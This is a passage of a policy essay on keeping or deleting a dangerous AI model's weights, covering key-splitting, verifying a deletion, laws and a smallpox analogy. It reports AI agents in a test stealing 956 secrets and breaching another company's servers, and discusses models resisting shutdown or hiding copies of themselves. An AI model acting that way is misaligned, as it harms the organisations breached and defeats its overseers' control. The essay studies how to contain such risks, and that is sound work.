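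Encryption protects the weights if the disk goes missing, as long as the thief doesn't have the key. The July incident shows why the key should be kept somewhere else. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI stored credentials and keys. OpenAI says these included keys to its package server and credentials for its monitoring tool, but doesn't mention keys to any weights. Changing the weights' keys afterwards was still a sensible precaution, although it doesn't protect an encrypted copy that somebody took earlier along with the old key.

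### Splitting the key

A developer can avoid trusting any one person with the key by dividing it into shares. The usual method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each of five people one point on it:

(1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63), (5, 92)

Any three holders can combine their points, work out the parabola and read off the 7. Two holders can't, because a parabola through their two points could cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

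Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance per year of obtaining each of the five key shares, and needs at least three. The chance of obtaining exactly three is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares from five. Adding the much smaller chances of obtaining four or five gives about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. The attacker would be about 260 times as likely to obtain a single key with the same 2% chance.

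However, the attacker can steal shares over many years, because a share stolen in the first year still works in the tenth unless the holders have replaced it. The holders can replace all the shares without changing the key by choosing a new parabola with the same value at x = 0. The old shares then don't work in combination with the new ones.

| Arrangement | Chance of compromise in one year | In ten years |
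|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 18% |
| Three of five shares, replaced every year | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Three of five shares, never replaced | 0.008% | 4.6% |

The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that the shares are exposed independently. Five employees of one company have the same boss and may keep their shares on the same model of security device. If there is a 0.1% chance per year of an event that exposes all five shares, such as an order from the chief executive or a flaw in the device, the total risk rises from 0.008% to about 0.11%. Adding more employees as holders would barely reduce it. Giving three of the five shares to outsiders, such as an auditor, a university and a government body, would reduce it more, because the company could no longer open the file alone. The three outsiders would have enough shares between them to decrypt the file, but they would still need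 to obtain it.

Splitting the key also protects against losing it, because the developer can still open the file if two holders die or lose their shares. Losing a single, unsplit key would in effect delete the model.

The safety gained from deletion depends on these arrangements. Suppose a revival today would do $10 billion of harm, that this figure halves every year, and that every compromise leads to a revival. The earlier formula then gives a total expected harm of 1.44 × $10 billion × the yearly chance of compromise. This is $288 million with a single key. With five shares replaced every year, it is $1.1 million, or about $16 million if one event could expose all the shares. Deletion would be easy to justify with the single key, but with the five shares, a modest amount of useful research could outweigh the risk of keeping the model.

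None of this protects a model while it runs. The holders have to combine their shares and decrypt the file to use the weights, and anyone who copies the decrypted weights from the machine's memory no longer needs the key. A developer that opens the archive every week for experiments will have a much higher risk than the one in the table. It should probably run the experiments on an isolated machine and erase its memory afterwards.

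### Proving a deletion

If OpenAI announced that it had deleted the model, outsiders would have no good way to check. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who watches staff shred a disk learns only that one copy is gone. The company itself might be honestly mistaken about whether other copies remain, as the overlooked checkpoint shows.

An inspector can verify that a particular machine no longer holds the model's weights by filling its entire storage with random data and then having the machine send all of it back. If a machine with 1,000 GB of storage returns 1,000 GB of correct data, it had no room left for the weights. This takes a few hours over a fast connection, but it can't rule out a copy on a disk elsewhere.

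Destroying the encryption key is better than hunting for copies, because it makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including those nobody remembers. But the inspector still has to believe that no copy of the key survives and that nobody saved the weights unencrypted. Hardware that generates a key that never leaves the device can help. If the developer encrypted the weights with such a key from the beginning of training, and kept reliable records of every time the device decrypted them, destroying the device would be fairly convincing evidence that no usable copy remains. It would be much less convincing if researchers had already used the model on ordinary machines, as OpenAI's researchers did.

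Records of access and copying are supporting evidence, but the developer controls them, and agents that have had administrator access could have altered them. Perhaps the best remaining safeguard is that an employee might report a hidden copy, since keeping one secret would usually require several people to lie for years. This can justify reasonable confidence that a model has been deleted, but not certainty.

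The difficulty also weakens deletion as a bargaining tool. If two companies or governments agreed to delete their most dangerous models, each would have to worry that the other had kept a copy.

### What the law reaches

A bill in the United States would require developers to keep dangerous models after stopping them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the government would check that it had complied. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

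The duty to preserve the weights makes sense for an investigation, but the bill sets no time limit on that duty and no security standard for storing them. A developer that thought deletion was the safest response would apparently have to wait, perhaps indefinitely. Restarting the model would presumably violate the shutdown order, so the bill does cover the developer's stored copy.

The bill might not have applied to the July attack. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the research model may well have qualified, since it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the bill excludes events during structured testing, and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of the test. The sponsors should clarify the exclusion in the bill's text, because laboratories run their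 least restrained models in tests.

Semafor raises a different objection, that a clever model might resist the switch or copy itself elsewhere first. The bill counts a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the Secretary could act at that stage. An order could stop the company's instances but not a copy on somebody else's server. The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology and offer it through a hosted service or something similar. It would not cover a thief, a hobbyist or many developers of open-weight models.

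Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model on the market to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. These measures concern what other people can obtain or use, so a provider that withdraws a model can still keep the weights. If the provider has published the weights, it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

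The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the European rules may therefore not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the breach. For models that are covered, the closest thing to a storage rule is a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Companies that sign it agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless a downloadable model is already at least as capable. They also agree to keep a register of every device and place where unpublished weights are stored, which would have been useful to OpenAI in July.

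California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and how they manage the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, includes loss of control among the risks it covers and has separate parts on security and incident response. The law does not let California order a shutdown or a deletion. Developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it results in death or injury. If a thief only stores the copy, no one has been hurt yet, so the developer may not have to tell the state about the theft when a search could do the most good.

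| Law | Copies the developer stores | Copies outside the developer's hands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Must preserve them after an order; no storage standard | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Must secure models on the market; research models largely exempt | Can order a withdrawal or recall, which can't retrieve downloads |
| California's SB 53 | Must publish security practices | Must report a theft that causes death or injury |

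Ordinary American criminal law fills part of the gap. Knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret is a crime, and unpublished weights would normally count as a trade secret, but prosecutors would still have to find the copy and its holder. If an AI agent has hidden a copy on a machine without the owner's knowledge, the law seems to offer little beyond the power to search the machine and delete the file.

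### Which smallpox arguments carry over

Destroying smallpox is a plausible goal partly because only two laboratories officially hold it. Similarly, a single company can control every copy of a private AI model for a while. The case for deletion is therefore strongest before the model is released or stolen. Deletion has almost no value once the weights are public, because no one then controls every copy. Other developers also tend to reach the same abilities within months, whereas another laboratory is very unlikely to produce smallpox by accident. OpenAI could delete its research model and find an equally capable one on the internet the following year.

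Model weights are much easier and safer to copy than a virus. Growing more virus takes living cells, protective equipment and a skilled worker, who is put at risk, whereas a single command can duplicate a model without endangering anyone. Inspectors learn something about the virus stock by counting the vials in Atlanta, but they would learn little about copies of a model elsewhere by counting the files on a company's servers. Secret stocks are a worry in both cases. The Russian example should make people more sceptical of declared inventories of AI models, because those are easier to falsify.

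Neither stored smallpox virus nor a stored AI model decays quickly. Disks and tapes often fail sooner than the sixty years that the forgotten smallpox vials lasted, so a hidden and neglected copy of a model may eventually become unreadable. But anyone looking after the file can copy it exactly to a new disk, so a developer's archive could last indefinitely.

Smallpox has become more dangerous in storage, while the harm an old AI model could do usually falls. Most of a model's danger comes early, so delaying the decision on deletion in effect means keeping the model, and strict custody matters most in the first year or two. The smallpox comparison is much closer for a model whose main danger is lasting knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

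The 1977 influenza virus probably escaped because people were working with it, and a dormant AI model is likewise safest when nobody runs it. This complicates the argument for keeping a model for research, because the experiments that justify keeping it are also when it could escape. A developer should have to say which experiments it plans and when it will finish them, something the smallpox programme never settled.

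The Pirbright Institute sequenced its rinderpest samples and then destroyed them, and the same approach would suit some AI models. OpenAI could keep the transcripts, the training records and a large set of the model's answers, run the most important experiments under close supervision, and then destroy the key. Researchers could no longer ask the model new questions, but that loss seems acceptable for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and won't let its own staff use.
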